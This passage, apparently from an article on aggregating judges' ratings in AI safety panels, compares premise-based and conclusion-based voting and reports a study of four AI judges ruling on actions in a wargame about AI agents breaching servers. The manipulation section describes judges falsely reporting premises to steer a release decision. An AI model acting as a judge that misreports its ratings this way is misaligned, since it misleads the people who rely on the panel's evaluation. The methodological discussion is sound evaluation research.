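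The result of the premise-based procedure depends on which questions the panel treats as premises. In the economic example, deriving output from the median productivity and employment gives 2,756 billion euros. If the panel instead treats productivity and output as the premises, it keeps the median output of 2,900 billion and derives employment of 27.4 million, although the median employment forecast was 26 million. A safety panel's premises can also overlap. A judge may call safeguards inadequate only because the model is so capable, in which case the safeguards rating already reflects the judge's view of capability.

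**Manipulation.** In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List show that the premise-based procedure is easier to manipulate than a vote on the conclusion alone. In the opening example, Judge 3 sees no dangerous capability and wants the developer to release the model. If Judge 3 falsely calls the safeguards adequate, only Judge 1 considers them inadequate, and the panel approves the release. Judge 2 can get the same result by falsely denying the dangerous capability. Neither judge would gain by misreporting if the panel voted only on the conclusion.

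Whether judges would misreport depends on what they care about. Judges who want the panel to get each premise right have no reason to misreport under the premise-based procedure. If all judges care only about the final decision and vote accordingly, the two procedures lead to the same decision, so the panel loses any extra warnings that voting on premises would have preserved. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding a successful misreport under the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large set of questions. This doesn't protect a panel with only two premises, because Judge 3 can easily see which misreport would work. With AI judges, the panel can ask about each premise in a separate conversation without mentioning the decision that depends on it.

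**Accuracy.** Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that the premise-based procedure is clearly better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, without a mistake on the way. If only the final answer matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. Five independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time on each premise show both effects:

| True state of the model | Held back, voting on premises | Held back, voting on the conclusion |
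|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards | 70% | 48% |
| Only one of the two | 14% | 7% |
| Neither | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Voting on the premises prevents many misses and adds some false alarms, a good trade for a panel that considers a miss much worse.

**Minority warnings.** In the opening example, only one judge wants to hold the model back, but the premise-based procedure makes that the panel's decision. With three premises, the panel can hold back a model that no judge would have held back. This happens when each of three judges rejects a different premise, because each premise still passes by two votes to one.

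When the link is "or", the effect reverses. Suppose one judge finds a danger in cybersecurity, another finds one in biology and the third finds neither. Two of the three want to hold the model back, but neither hazard has a majority, so a panel that votes on the premises releases it. With the five judges from the table, voting on the premises catches 86 percent of models that have exactly one of the two hazards, while voting on the conclusion catches 93 percent. But voting on the conclusion also flags 52 percent of harmless models, compared with 30 percent for voting on the premises. Safety panels often check for several separate hazards, any one of which is reason enough to act, so they should be wary of majority voting on the premises.

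A panel can fix this by lowering the quota on the premises. Because it derives the conclusion from the premises, it can use any quotas without contradicting itself. For instance, it could accept that a dangerous capability exists if two of five judges flag it, and still require a majority to call the safeguards inadequate. But if only one judge has found the capability, neither procedure results in an alarm under majority rule, even if all five judges agree that the safeguards are inadequate.

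### Four AI judges and a 20-sided die

Linked ratings can go wrong even within a single ruling. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule on 378 scripted player actions from nine runs of a wargame about AI agents that break into a company's servers. For each action, a judge set a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 formed a panel.

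Epstein first took the median of the four difficulties and, separately, the median of the four modifiers. On one action the judges gave these values:

| | Difficulty | Modifier | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 14 | +3 | 50% |
| Second judge | 11 | +3 | 65% |
| Third judge | 17 | +9 | 65% |
| Fourth judge | 12 | +6 | 75% |
| Separate medians | 13 | +4.5 | 60% |
| Median of the chances | – | – | 65% |

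The second and third judges agree exactly about the action's chances, since both require a roll of at least 8. They divide the ruling differently between the difficulty and the modifier, so the range of difficulties, from 11 to 17, makes the judges seem to disagree more than they do. Taking separate medians ignores this link between the two numbers and produces a difficulty and a modifier that no judge gave together.

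Epstein's remedy converts each judge's two numbers into the probability of success they imply, takes the median of the four probabilities, and converts that median back into a difficulty with no modifier, which here is 8. Over the whole study, the two rules disagreed on 307 of 378 rulings, by 1.98 points of difficulty on average and by as much as 7. Many of these differences would not have changed whether the action succeeded on a given roll.

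Looking at only one of two linked numbers can also make a whole panel seem biased. The panel's average chance of success was 75.4 percent, almost the same as the 74.3 percent under the game's rulebook. But the panel's average difficulty was 5.91, compared with 9.29 under the rulebook, which also used modifiers, so the panel looked far more lenient on difficulty alone.

A safety panel that rates both the likelihood and the severity of a harm can apply the same remedy by multiplying each judge's two ratings to get an expected harm before pooling. The geometric median, which *RoPoLL* used to keep each judge's scores together, is only a partial substitute because it preserves the link between ratings when one is the sum of the others, but not when one is their product.

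### Does disagreement show which rulings are fragile?

Epstein also recorded the gap between the panel's highest and lowest probabilities for each ruling. The width of this gap had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel reversed the rulebook's outcome, although Epstein had expected rulings with a wide gap to be fragile. The panel reversed the outcome in 9.1 percent of rulings with a narrow gap, 10.9 percent with a medium one and 10.5 percent with a wide one.

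Only 44 rulings had a narrow gap and four of them changed, so this is a limited test. A reversal also depends on the die roll and on how far the panel's median was from the rulebook's value, and judges can disagree widely even when their median matches the rulebook. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Shang and colleagues' finding that split votes are less reliable than unanimous ones. They compared votes with human labels, and Epstein's game has no correct answers to compare votes with.

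The judges' own reports of uncertainty didn't help either. They could say they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any judge reported was 0.56.

Running the same judge again is a more direct check. Epstein reran two of the judges and found that 14 to 16 percent of outcomes changed when the judge set the difficulty freely, compared with 3 to 6 percent when the judge started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it.

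The effect of such changes on a conclusion depends on how many rulings the conclusion uses. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed in all four repeated set-ups. Another depended on 190 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed in only one set-up. A panel can count in advance how many of its linked ratings a verdict depends on.

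### Judges first or criteria first?

Even when its criteria aren't logically linked, a panel that wants one overall score has to combine its ratings twice, across criteria and across judges. It can combine each judge's ratings into one score and then pool those scores across judges, or pool the judges' ratings on each criterion and then combine the results across criteria.

Suppose three judges rate a model's danger in biology, cybersecurity and deception. Each finds one serious problem, each in a different area. The first judge's ratings are 9, 3 and 3, the second's are 3, 9 and 3, and the third's are 3, 3 and 9.

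| Across criteria | Across judges | Criteria first | Judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | Median | 5 | 3 |
| Highest | Median | 9 | 3 |
| Highest | Highest | 9 | 9 |

With means, it makes no difference whether the panel combines ratings across judges or across criteria first, because either way it adds up the same nine numbers and divides by nine. With medians, the order can affect whether the model reaches a threshold of 5. Each judge's average is 5, so the median judge's score is 5. But the median rating on each criterion is 3, because two of the three judges saw no serious problem there, so combining across judges first gives a score of 3.

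The third row shows the largest gap. If one serious hazard is enough to make a model dangerous, the panel should take the highest rating across the criteria. All three judges then score the model 9, but pooling their ratings before taking the highest removes all three warnings.

Pooling the criteria first isn't always the more cautious choice. If three judges rate three criteria, and each gives a 1 to a different criterion and a 6 to the other two, each judge's average is 4.3, but the median on every criterion is 6.

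When some ratings are missing, the order of averaging also matters for means. Suppose one judge rates biology 8 and cybersecurity 4, and another rates only cybersecurity, at 2. Averaging across judges first gives 8 for biology and 3 for cybersecurity, or 5.5 overall. Averaging each judge's ratings first gives 6 and 2, or 4 overall. The first order gives each criterion equal weight, as the AI Safety Index does with its domains, and the second gives each judge equal weight.
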